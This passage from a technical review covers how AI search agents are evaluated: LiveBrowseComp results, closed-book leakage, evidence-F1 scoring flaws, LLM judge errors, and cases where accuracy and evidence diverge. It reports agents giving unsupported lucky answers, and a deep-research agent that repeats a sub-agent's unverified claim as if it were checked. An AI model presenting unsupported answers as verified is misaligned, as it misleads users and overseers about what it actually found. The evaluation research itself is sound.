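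*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the closed-book successes to broad knowledge and stresses that a model can answer such questions without having seen the test. That is plausible for most of the scores, but MiniMax's is harder to explain this way. MiniMax has 230 billion parameters, while the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models have between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion, yet its closed-book score on BrowseComp was about twice theirs. A leak of BrowseComp questions into its training data would explain this, although the closed-book score alone can't prove it.

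### Searching when the evidence is gone

The same researchers then tested what happens when an agent can search but can't find the answer. They removed every document marked as supporting an answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. The agents could still send queries as usual, but the searches returned only irrelevant documents or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 (%) | Evidence removed, pass@4 (%) | Minimum share of closed-book successes lost (%) |
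|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 65 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 60 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 69 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 | 76 |

Every model did worse with this severely limited search tool than with no tool. The last column is calculated from the break-even formula. On average, the agents must have missed at least 76% of the questions they had answered correctly closed-book. This minimum assumes that using the tool corrected none of their closed-book errors, and any corrections would make the percentage higher.

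*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and go wrong when they find no confirmation. In this view, a sound agent would ignore the useless results and keep its plausible answer.

But the instructions may account for part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told the models to make their best educated guess when uncertain and to commit to it. The agents' default prompt told them to research rigorously, use several sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that suspects the right answer but withholds it because it finds no support has followed its instructions, yet scores zero. Agents that ran out of steps or context still had to give a final answer, but were told to base it on the information they had gathered.

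Hard negatives may also have misled some agents into a wrong answer, which is a more serious failure than declining to guess. Two further runs would help distinguish these explanations. One would give the agents the closed-book instruction to guess. The other would have the search tool return no results, leaving no misleading documents to follow.

Whether an agent should keep an answer from memory also depends on what its user needs. A correct answer is still ungrounded if no available document supports it. The agent could give the answer anyway and say that it comes from memory, which would preserve the information without presenting it as something found in the documents.

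### Where the queries come from

The researchers traced the key information in each of the agents' search queries to its first appearance. They attributed a query to the model if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and to retrieval if it first appeared in a search result. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning. This share grew as the search went on and exceeded 60% in the later rounds.

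This shows that the models supplied many of the ideas they searched for. Guessing and checking can be a reasonable way to search. A person trying to identify a musician from a few clues might also think of a likely name and look it up. The method fails when the searcher can't think of the right candidate or doesn't drop a wrong one. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that agents often responded to a failed search by just rewording the query.

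When a search returned a supporting document, the agents usually did not use it. The researchers counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1. These figures probably understate the use of evidence somewhat, because an agent might return to a document after more than three rounds, and it has nothing new to mention from a second document that repeats a known fact.

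### Questions about the last 90 days

LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions released in May 2026, tests search without help from memory. The researchers wrote questions that depend on facts published within the previous 90 days. The facts come from six regularly updated sources covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Since a model might learn about a major event soon after it happened, the researchers kept only obscure subjects, such as films with few votes on a film database.

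One question asks what year someone found a particular flaw in an email marketing tool. A model could know the answer, 2020. But the question identifies the flaw partly by its severity score, which is 0.7 points higher than that of another flaw disclosed in 2026, so the solver has to find the newer flaw first.

Each question then had to pass several checks:

- Reviewers followed the writer's chain of evidence from page to page and confirmed the answer.
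- Four models with search tools each made eight attempts, and reviewers checked whether any of the other answers they produced also fitted the question.
- Three people tried to solve it with web search, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes.
- Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and dropped the question if they could replace all of it.

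All 11 models scored below 2% (fewer than seven questions) without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with search. The scores in the table are averages over four attempts, not pass@4.

| Model, with search | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | −28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | −35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | −27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | −27.0 |
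| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | −23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | −13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | −34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | −30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | −30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | −30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | −32.4 |

This is about the clearest evidence available that a tool can supply what a model lacks. As on ToolQA, the models got almost nothing right from memory, so even if search had spoiled all of those answers, it would have lowered their scores by less than two points. The rescue rate must have been at least 26% for MiniMax and 42% for GPT-5.4. Unlike ToolQA, these questions are about the real world, and the agents had to search the open web.

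The scores are also much lower than on BrowseComp. The abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the published scores show drops of 14 to 36. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of the models' memory advantage. As evidence, they had people attempt questions from both sets with only a search engine, spending at least two hours before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions do not seem harder for a human searcher.

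Memory may not explain the whole drop. All the agents used the same commercial search service, which may cover obscure recent pages less well than older ones. Questions that are equally hard for people could also differ in difficulty for a model, for instance if the evidence for some of them is in a database that the model's page reader handles badly.

The agents' search patterns fit the memory explanation. On BrowseComp, they answered a sizeable group of questions within very few turns, as one would expect if they had already recalled a likely answer and only had to confirm it. Far fewer questions were answered this quickly on LiveBrowseComp, where most searches took longer.

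The models' ranking changed less than the researchers suggest. Its correlation with the BrowseComp ranking was 0.74, on a scale where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, that difference could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek v3.2 moved the most, rising from last place to sixth. The top four models are too close to rank reliably, since the standard error of a score on 335 questions can be up to 2.7 points.

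A test like this also goes out of date quickly. Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data may include the events that were new in May. Testers would need to run the questions closed-book again to confirm that this model can't answer them from memory.

### What search can't supply

A search engine returns information only in response to a query, so what a search agent finds depends on the queries its model writes. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tried to measure how much this matters. They divided the agent's work among three models. The first split the question into smaller ones, the second searched for answers to these and reported the results, and the third wrote the final answer from the original question and the reports. The third was always Qwen3-32B, so that differences in writing the answer would not affect the comparison.

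Replacing a small model with larger ones raised exact-match accuracy by about 11 points across five tests of multi-step questions when the model's job was to break down the question, but by only about 2.6 points when its job was to search. Cai and colleagues conclude that breaking down the question is the bottleneck.

Part of the 11-point improvement could come from memory, though. A larger model has memorized more facts, so it may put a likely answer into a sub-question, much as the agents on BrowseComp-Plus searched for their own guesses. The searching model was instructed to rely on the documents it retrieved, but it would still be checking the larger model's guess. Repeating the comparison on facts too recent for the larger model to have memorized would show how much of the improvement remains without this advantage.

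### Calling a tool only when it helps

In selective calling, the model or a separate program first estimates whether a tool call is likely to help. If it isn't, the model answers directly. A perfect selector would keep all the rescued answers and avoid all the spoiled ones, so its gain over the baseline would be (1 − a) × r.

For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a perfect selector would gain only 2.2 points over using no tools, from the 55 rescued answers out of 2,500. Accuracy would be 92.9%, compared with 90.7% without tools and 76.6% with the calculator on every question. Nearly all the improvement over using the calculator on every question would come from not using it. DeepEyesV2, the image agent, had more to gain, since a perfect selector would turn its net effect of about zero into a gain of 9.3 points. A real selector would gain less, because it can't predict which answers will change by chance.

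For a selector that makes mistakes, suppose it allows a share t of the calls that would rescue an answer and a share f of those that would spoil one. With b rescues and c spoiled answers in total, it beats the no-tool baseline when:

t × b > f × c, or t / f > c / b

With GPT-4.1-mini's calculator, there were 408 harmful calls and 55 helpful ones, a ratio (c/b) of about 7.4. To break even, a selector that allowed 74% of the helpful calls could allow no more than 10% of the harmful ones. On LiveBrowseComp, almost no calls can do harm, so an agent that searches every time is hard to beat on accuracy.

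Cost is another reason to call tools selectively. Let p₁ be the chance of a correct answer with the tool and p₀ the chance without it. A call that costs k is worth making when p₁ − p₀ is greater than k/v, where v is the value of a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth 50 times the cost of a call, the call needs to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points.

These chances are hard to estimate before making the call. Sun, Liu and colleagues used an internal signal to estimate them, which cut calls by 38% but lowered accuracy by 1.7%. If that loss is in percentage points and the agent would otherwise make one call per question, 100 questions need 38 fewer calls and yield 1.7 fewer correct answers. This is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than about 22 calls. That might not be true for a calculator that takes little compute, but it could be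 for a long web search.

After each search, the agent must decide whether to do another. Cai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to make this decision by imitating a much larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They kept a two-search example only if the larger model had succeeded originally but failed when rerun with a limit of one search. The training data thus included a second search only where it appeared necessary for success. They also included successful single-search runs, some of them from the small model itself, to preserve its existing abilities.

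After this training, the small model matched the accuracy of a frontier model in the same role while using 37% fewer tokens. The filter may have let some unnecessary second searches into the training data, because a run limited to one search can also fail by chance. Requiring several single-search runs to fail would remove most of these cases, but it would take more computation and leave fewer examples.

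## How evidence-F1 is computed and what can distort it

Evidence-F1 compares the evidence a system names with the gold evidence. The score depends heavily on what counts as named and on whether the gold list is complete.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the named items that are gold, and recall is the share of the gold items that the system named. F1 is their harmonic mean:

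F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the problem about Natalia's clips, only sentence 2 is gold. If a model names sentences 0 and 2, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The formula simplifies to 2h/(m + g), where m is the number of items named, h is the number of those that are gold, and g is the number of items in the gold list. In this example, that is 2/(2 + 1).

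F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by naming every sentence as evidence. If only one of five sentences is evidence, naming all five gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2. The ordinary average would be 0.6, but F1 is only 0.33.

An extra sentence lowers evidence-F1 more when the gold list is short. It reduces a perfect score to 0.67 on the Natalia problem, but only to 0.91 on the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone, which has five gold sentences. Evidence scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

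Evidence-F1 also depends on how it is averaged. Yang and colleagues score each HotpotQA question separately and average the scores. If a system returns only the one gold sentence for one question, then five wrong sentences for a question with five gold ones, its mean F1 is 0.5. Pooling the sentences from both questions before calculating F1 gives 0.17.

### HotpotQA's joint score

HotpotQA calls its gold sentences "supporting facts" and computes supporting-fact F1 with the formula above. Yang and colleagues also define a joint score for the answer and the evidence. They multiply the precision of the answer's words by the precision of the evidence, do the same for recall, and calculate F1 from the two products.

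Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun band" where the reference is "Malfunkshun", and names four of the five supporting facts with nothing superfluous:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Evidence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Joint | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

*Compiled Memory* (2026) also reports a "joint F1" on HotpotQA, but calculates it by multiplying the two F1 scores, which would give 0.59 here. The two versions sometimes differ, so joint F1 results are not always comparable.

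Either a wrong answer or wrong evidence is enough to make the joint score zero, so readers still need the separate scores to tell the two apart.

People do not score 100 either. Yang and colleagues had at least three more crowd workers answer each of 1,000 questions, then compared the original worker's response with the closest new one. The answer and the full set of supporting facts both matched exactly in only 52.3% of cases, although the joint F1 was 82.6%. Workers agreed less on supporting facts than on answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing evidence is more subjective.

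In the Mother Love Bone question, for example, one of the five supporting facts is that the band formed in Seattle in 1987, which hardly helps to identify the singer's earlier band. A careful reader could leave it out and lose a fifth of the recall.

### What counts as named evidence

Researchers could compare the gold evidence with the documents a search agent retrieves, opens, or cites. Suppose a question has three gold documents, and the agent's searches return ten documents, including all three. The agent opens two of the ten, one of them gold, and cites only the gold one in its answer.

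| What the score counts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents retrieved | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Documents opened | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Documents cited | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The three F1 scores are similar, but they measure different things. The first mostly measures the search engine and the queries, and the last measures how the agent presents its sources.

Retrieving a page is weak evidence that the agent used it. Pagadala and colleagues looked at ten runs in which Qwen3.5 adopted a wrong answer from a hint. The gold page appeared in the search results in eight of these runs, but the agent opened it in only three. Counting only opened pages can miss evidence the agent used, since it can learn a fact from the preview without opening the page.

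Chen and colleagues report the recall of retrieved documents on BrowseComp-Plus separately from the precision and recall of cited documents. *CORE* also measures recall over retrieved documents, whether or not the agent cites them. It notes that this recall can be lower than accuracy because several documents may establish the same fact and an agent needs only one.

Some benchmarks score the agent's actions. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the source of a planted data fault, calculates evidence precision, recall and F1 from the record of the agent's investigation. It flags a correct diagnosis as a lucky guess if the evidence falls below a threshold. Other benchmarks score only the final answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares the pages an agent cites with the smallest set needed to answer the question.

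Zhang and colleagues compute evidence-F1 from the sentence numbers that the model itself lists, with or without tools. They don't give a formula or say how they average the scores. They probably use the standard formula, but other researchers can't be sure of reproducing the scores exactly.

The two GSM8K prompts also differ slightly in which sentences the model must list. The no-tool model must list those it "actually used", while the agent must list those that are "real evidence". If three sentences state the same fact, a model might correctly list one under the first prompt and all three under the second. This difference in wording could cause a small difference in evidence-F1 between the baseline and the agent.

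Either list is self-reported by the model. *GroundedVDR* (2026) notes that models may leave out evidence they used or support a claim with a different valid source.

"Evidence F1" has no fixed meaning. In *FireWorldBench* (2026), which tests predictions about fires, it measures whether a report mentions the right regions and physical variables. Software finds these by matching text, so the report does not have to cite anything.

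### When correct evidence counts as wrong

The formula treats every item outside the gold list as an error. This goes badly wrong in the version of the GSM8K test where Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases of the evidence. The results without tools were:

| Model | Evidence-F1, original (%) | Evidence-F1, paraphrases added (%) | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, paraphrases added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
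| Qwen3-4B | 89.78 | 19.44 | 91.0 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.48 | 35.00 | 94.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.99 | 25.91 | 93.2 | 89.8 |

With paraphrases as distractors, Qwen3-4B's evidence-F1 fell by 70 points, while its accuracy fell by less than seven. Its accuracy was even lower with rumours and with sentences about other people, but its evidence-F1 stayed at 78% and 90% respectively. So the paraphrases lowered evidence-F1 by giving the model many more sentences that were reasonable to name but did not count, rather than by confusing it unusually badly.

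In the Natalia problem, one added sentence gives the April sales as 48, and another puts the May sales at half of April's. A model that names only these two has enough information to calculate 72, yet its evidence-F1 is zero. If it also names the gold sentence, it gets 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Naming the gold sentence with eight paraphrases gives 0.2, close to Qwen3-4B's average. But a model that names only the gold sentence a fifth of the time, and only paraphrases otherwise, would also average 0.2, so the average doesn't distinguish the two behaviors.

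GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases under instructions to preserve the meaning and add no new facts. If it followed them, a model that named a paraphrase was wrong only because the sentence was not the original. Some of the lost points may still be deserved, since a model that names only the April sentence leaves out half of the evidence.

This one version lowers the overall scores. Qwen3-4B's evidence-F1 without tools averages 73.4% over all five versions, but 86.9% excluding the paraphrases. For Qwen3-32B the average rises from 80.4% to 91.7%, and for GPT-4.1-mini from 78.8% to 92.0%.

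It also affects how errors are sorted, because the label "evidence drift" depends on an evidence-F1 below 0.5. On the paraphrase version, Qwen3-4B with a calculator had an average evidence-F1 of 19.45%. At least 61% of its answers must therefore have fallen below the threshold, since the average would otherwise have been above 19.5%. Many of those answers may have had sound evidence, so some of the errors labeled "evidence drift" probably had nothing to do with bad evidence.

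The rumours can cause a milder form of the same problem. The rumour about Natalia's May sales is vaguer than the gold sentence but partly agrees with it, so listing both is not a serious mistake.

The scoring also seems to have differed between models. In the oracle condition that removes the distractors, GPT-4.1-mini's evidence-F1 is exactly 100% for every version of both tests, while the Qwen models score about 84% to 90% on GSM8K and 47% to 50% on HotpotQA. On the original HotpotQA questions, which had no added distractors, GPT-4.1-mini scored 58% as an ordinary agent. A rise from 58% to 100% on apparently the same input is hard to explain by better reading. The software may have filled in the gold list automatically or given the model only the gold sentences. In either case, the 100% is not comparable with the Qwen scores.

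### How often gold lists are incomplete

Paraphrases planted by an experimenter are an extreme case, but ordinary documents also repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions from two benchmarks on long documents with text, tables and charts. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7, so an agent that cites page 34 gets no credit, even though the answer, 92%, appears twice on that page and also in the text beside the chart.

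In the first benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions the analysis applied to had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the gold evidence. In the second, where systems choose from a list of retrieved passages and images, a non-gold item was enough to establish a needed fact in 28% of questions. Claude did the labelling, and two people checked a sample. They found copies in two of the 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had marked as having none, so the true rates may be closer to a third. The audit did not include HotpotQA, whose short Wikipedia passages may repeat facts less often. Even within the first benchmark, the rate varied from 4% for tutorial slides to 54% for financial reports.

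Gold lists can also contain too much. For a third of the questions in the second benchmark, the list included items that stated no needed fact, such as a table caption. For nearly half of the questions, two gold items repeated each other. If the only gold items are A and B and both state the same fact, a system that cites only A has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, although it has cited enough evidence.

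Evidence lists that contain several copies of the same fact favor systems that cite a lot. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published systems so that citing one copy of a fact was enough, which raised the mean F1 from 0.533 to 0.601. Among the 65 systems that originally scored at least 0.5, the rescoring reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cited 4.7 items per question, fell from 9th place to 19th. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on this task rose from 20th to 4th, and the trained Qwen2.5 models cited only 1.5 to 2 items per question. Most of the change came from no longer requiring systems to cite the same fact twice, while accepting copies when calculating precision hardly changed the ranking.

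Some audits do not count duplicate pages as a problem. In *DocScope* (2026), human reviewers looked for evidence missing from the gold list and separated indispensable pages from duplicates. They found that indispensable pages were rarely missing and concluded that the benchmark was sound. This is reassuring about the reference answers, but citing a duplicate page can still lower evidence-F1.

### Grouping equivalent evidence

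The most direct remedy is to list the facts an answer needs and group together all the passages that establish the same fact. The Natalia problem needs two facts, 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The gold sentence belongs to both groups, and each paraphrase belongs to at least one. A model that cites one paraphrase for each month covers both facts with no wrong citations, so its F1 rises from 0 to 1.

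Yuan and colleagues use two versions of recall for this. In their main version, a gold item counts as found if the system cites either the item itself or copies of all its facts. Citing only the April paraphrase would give a recall of zero, because the gold sentence also covers May. The other version counts facts directly and gives 0.5. Neither version penalises a system for citing ten copies of one fact, so a researcher who cares about concise citations has to measure conciseness separately.

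Building these classes would take little work for the GSM8K test, because the experimenters know which sentences they added as paraphrases and would only have to mark which facts each one states. In long documents, someone has to find the copies first and decide how close a match must be, since "about a third" may support one answer but be too vague for another that depends on 33%.

Automatic methods make many mistakes here. Yuan and colleagues tried matching the numbers and key phrases of each fact, but only 21% of the matches established the fact, because the same number often appears with an unrelated meaning. Two small open models did better as judges. Of the matches the first model accepted, 78% were correct, but it found only 58% of the true matches. The second model found 87% of the true matches, but only 65% of those it accepted were correct. Stronger models might do better, but they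 would need the same check against human labels.

A simpler option is to stop penalising citations outside the gold list. *EvidenT* (2026), which evaluates assistants for company employees, counts an answer as grounded if it cites at least one gold document. Its experts could not list every valid source in a changing collection, so this rule avoids marking many valid citations as errors. But an assistant that cites everything it retrieves would pass whenever a gold document is among the results. It would also pass the separate check for invented citations, which only tests whether the assistant retrieved the documents it cites.

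### Scoring claims instead of passages

Other measures are based on the claims in an answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) aims to stop models from earning credit for facts missing from the retrieved documents. Suppose a reference answer has four claims and the documents support two. If all four count, a model that sticks to the documents can get at most half marks, while one that recites all four from memory gets full marks.

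Their solution, which Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, also use, is to count only the reference claims that the documents support:

answer correctness = supported reference claims in the answer / all supported reference claims

Both models in the example now score 2/2. To combine scores across questions, the researchers add up the model's scores on the answerable questions it answered, meaning those the documents could answer. Dividing this sum by the number of questions the model answered gives a kind of precision, and dividing it by the number of answerable questions gives a kind of recall. Suppose six of ten questions are answerable, and a model answers eight, including five of the six. If its scores on those five add up to 4, precision is 4/8, recall is 4/6, and the answer-correctness F1 is 0.57.

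This precision falls when a model answers questions it should have refused. Adding a false claim to an otherwise correct answer does not lower it, because the formula counts only reference claims. The measure removes the advantage of knowing extra facts, but it does not show whether the model derived its answer from the documents. The model that recited all four claims from memory gets full credit for the two that the documents support.

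Sim and colleagues score citations separately. They use an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to check whether the cited documents together support each statement. Recall depends on this check, and precision depends on whether each citation contributes something of its own. The grounded-citation F1 combines the two. It doesn't require a list of gold passages, so a paraphrase can count as support. But the entailment model may misjudge an answer of "72 clips", because no sentence gives that total and the model would have to do the sum.

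Recall in evidence-F1 is the share of the gold evidence that the system found, while recall in citation scoring is usually the share of the answer's statements that their citations support. A one-sentence answer that its citations fully support can therefore have perfect citation recall and still miss most of the evidence needed for a full answer.

### Errors in the judges

Any measure that accepts paraphrases needs a person or a model to decide what counts as support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 systems. Both rated whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. When people worked from scratch, their rating matched GPT-4o's in 56% of 6,742 cases. People found no support in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 18%, so the model was more lenient.

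Agreement rose to 72% when people saw GPT-4o's rating first, but its rating may have influenced theirs. The human ratings are not a reliable standard either. Another person reassessed 537 cases and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges, although agreement was low with both. The rankings of whole systems were much more stable than the individual ratings. Such a judge may therefore be good enough to compare systems' average scores, but not to decide whether a particular answer is supported.

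Adding more judges does not necessarily help. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among models with different standards still has no correct reference point, and uses gold labels to estimate the remaining error.

A judge's mistakes can also bias a comparison between tools and no tools. *NEIGHBOR* (2026) tested an agent that answers residents' questions about local services, and had both an expert and a language model rate 350 answers. The language model's average ratings were within 0.42 points of the expert's for models without tools, but 0.99 to 1.95 points below the expert's for the versions with tools.

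Much of this difference comes from the judge's instructions, which required it to treat any detail missing from the reference answer as invented, such as an office's opening hours that the agent had looked up. The expert could accept such details if they did not contradict the reference. This is the incomplete-gold problem again, but here it mainly affects answers produced with tools. A check of the judge against human ratings should therefore report its errors separately for the agent and the no-tool baseline, because a single average could hide a bias against one of them.

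## How accuracy and evidence scores come apart

Even with a perfect judge and a complete gold list, evidence-F1 need not rise and fall with accuracy. An answer can be right or wrong and its evidence adequate or inadequate, so each question has four possible outcomes:

| Answer | Evidence | With Natalia's clips | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Adequate | Answers 72, names sentence 2 | The agent works from the evidence, or remembers the answer and finds a matching sentence |
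| Right | Inadequate | Answers 72, names sentence 3 | Memory, elimination, luck or a careless citation |
| Wrong | Adequate | Answers 24, names sentence 2 | A reasoning error, an ignored tool output, or a scorer that rejects a correct wording |
| Wrong | Inadequate | Answers 96, names sentence 3 | A failed search, or a distractor taken for evidence |

### Right answers without the evidence

The closed-book scores in *LiveBrowseComp* suggest that search agents often know an answer before they look for it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found the same with agents that analyse scientific data. On 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, Claude agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and then asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels.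 The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and its answer received full marks.

Zhang and Li then altered the data to see how many correct answers depended on it. They gave credit only if the agent changed or qualified its answer when they removed the evidence, and switched to another option when they changed the evidence to support it. Only 41% of answers were correct and passed both tests. This standard is strict because an agent that uses the data to rule out every other option may keep its answer without the direct evidence, and so get no credit.

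*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes an experiment that makes lucky answers easy to recognise. Two versions of a problem look identical to the model, but a hidden value makes the same answer right in one and wrong in the other. The model can use a tool to request that value. In 21 of 64 cases, it gave a definite answer without enough evidence, and 11 of those answers were right by accident. The other 43 answers were right and supported by evidence.

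The researchers then added a program that requested the missing evidence whenever it detected an unsupported answer. With this program, all 64 answers were correct and supported. The number of correct answers rose by 10 and the number of supported answers by 21, so reporting accuracy alone would have left out about half of the improvement.

Correct answers can even contradict the evidence. *EviDial* (2026) tested three models on predicting depression without tools. Each model got 52 of 87 items right, and all three were right on the same 42. Of those 42, eight had sufficient evidence for the correct label, six had sufficient evidence for the opposite label, and 28 had partial or no evidence. A prompt that required a decisive quotation before the answer did not solve the problem, because a prompt cannot add evidence that the material lacks.

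An agent can also make an unsupported answer look verified. In a case from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the agent had to identify an essay whose author later gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A sub-agent reported a scholar with seven such talks, but the record contains no search that supports this claim. The main agent repeated the claim as though it had been checked, and still gave the correct title.

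### Wrong answers despite the evidence

In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) built an agent that stores every paragraph it reads. When the agent finishes searching, a new call to the same model answers using only the question and the stored text. They tested the agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and checked whether the agent had read every paragraph marked as supporting the answer.

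| Test and model | Exact match (%) | No match, all evidence read (%) | No match, some evidence unread (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Haiku 4.5 | 54.3 | 28.6 | 17.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Haiku 4.5 | 60.2 | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| MuSiQue, Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini | 58.8 | 19.2 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-4.1 mini | 65.6 | 26.5 | 7.9 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4.1 mini | 44.6 | 17.9 | 37.5 |

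Of the 2,758 answers that did not match the reference, 1,510 (55%) came after the agent had read all the marked paragraphs. A different agent in the same study made this kind of error when asked who was the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It read that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it answered "Eleanor" in all five attempts.

The 55% probably overstates the reasoning failures, because exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. On HotpotQA, Haiku matched the reference 54.3% of the time, but its average word-overlap score was 72.6%, so many rejected answers must have shared words with the reference. Formatting can also cause rejections. The scorer used by Pagadala and colleagues, for example, rejected answers in bold type.

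Improving how an agent produces its final answer can raise accuracy without any new evidence. Diehl and Lim had their agent search 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs, then used a fresh model call to produce the final answer. With GPT-4.1 mini, this answer scored 21.2 points higher in word overlap than the one submitted during the search. The gain for Haiku was 6.9 points. Both answers followed the same search, so a score for the retrieved documents would not have changed. Some of the gain may come from runs that used up their turns before submitting an answer.

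The same mistake can come from failing to find the evidence or from failing to use it. In the runs by Pagadala and colleagues, the gold page had usually appeared in the search results when Qwen3.5 adopted a wrong hint, but it appeared in none of the 21 runs in which Nemotron did so. If retrieving the page counts as having the evidence, most of these errors by Qwen3.5 are failures to use it, while all of Nemotron's are failures to find it.

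An agent's evidence can also score well when its answer is wrong. *SearchAtlas* (2026) scores how coherently an agent's searches connect the clues in a question to its answer. In one run, the agent settled on Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without supporting evidence, then kept collecting facts about them even though some contradicted the question. The search still scored highly because it was well organised, though around the wrong target.

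### What two averages leave open

Suppose that 86% of an agent's answers are correct and 54% have adequate evidence. If a and e are these two shares, the share x with both must satisfy:

max(0, a + e − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(a, e)

Between 40% and 54% of answers are both correct and supported by adequate evidence. The share can't be higher than 54% because only 54% of answers have adequate evidence. It can't be lower than 40% because only 14% of answers are wrong. Even if all the wrong answers had adequate evidence, that would leave 40% of answers that have adequate evidence and are correct.

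| Outcome | Smallest overlap (%) | Largest overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, adequate evidence | 40 | 54 |
| Right, inadequate evidence | 46 | 32 |
| Wrong, adequate evidence | 14 | 0 |
| Wrong, inadequate evidence | 0 | 14 |

These two agents have the same average accuracy and evidence scores but different problems. The first always has adequate evidence when it is wrong, so it needs to reason better. The second never has adequate evidence when it is wrong, so it needs to find more. If correctness and adequate evidence were statistically independent, about 46% of answers would have both, but there is little reason to expect independence, since good evidence usually helps an agent answer correctly.

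The figures are close to those for GPT-4.1-mini as a HotpotQA agent, which had an accuracy of 86.44% and an evidence-F1 of 53.87%. But 53.87% is an average score, not the share of answers with adequate evidence. If "adequate" means an F1 of at least 0.5, that share could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%. All the answers could score 0.54, or 8% could score 1 and the rest just under 0.5. Given the accuracy and the average evidence-F1, the mean evidence-F1 of the correct answers must be between about 47% and 63%.

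The limits are more useful when the accuracy and evidence scores are both counts of questions. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave GPT-5.4 the same 100 difficult questions with each of three search services. Another model, Kimi K2.6, judged whether any result or page the agent saw was enough to answer the question.

| Search service | Correct answers | Questions with sufficient evidence visible |
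|---|---|---|
| Brave | 25 | 33 |
| Tavily | 25 | 24 |
| Firecrawl | 26 | 19 |

With Firecrawl, only 19 questions had sufficient evidence, so at least seven correct answers lacked it. With Brave, at least eight answers were wrong even though sufficient evidence was visible. In one Brave error, the agent answered that the singer Blake Shelton had won nine seasons in a given period. A search result listed the five seasons he won in that period, but others nearby mentioned his nine lifetime wins.

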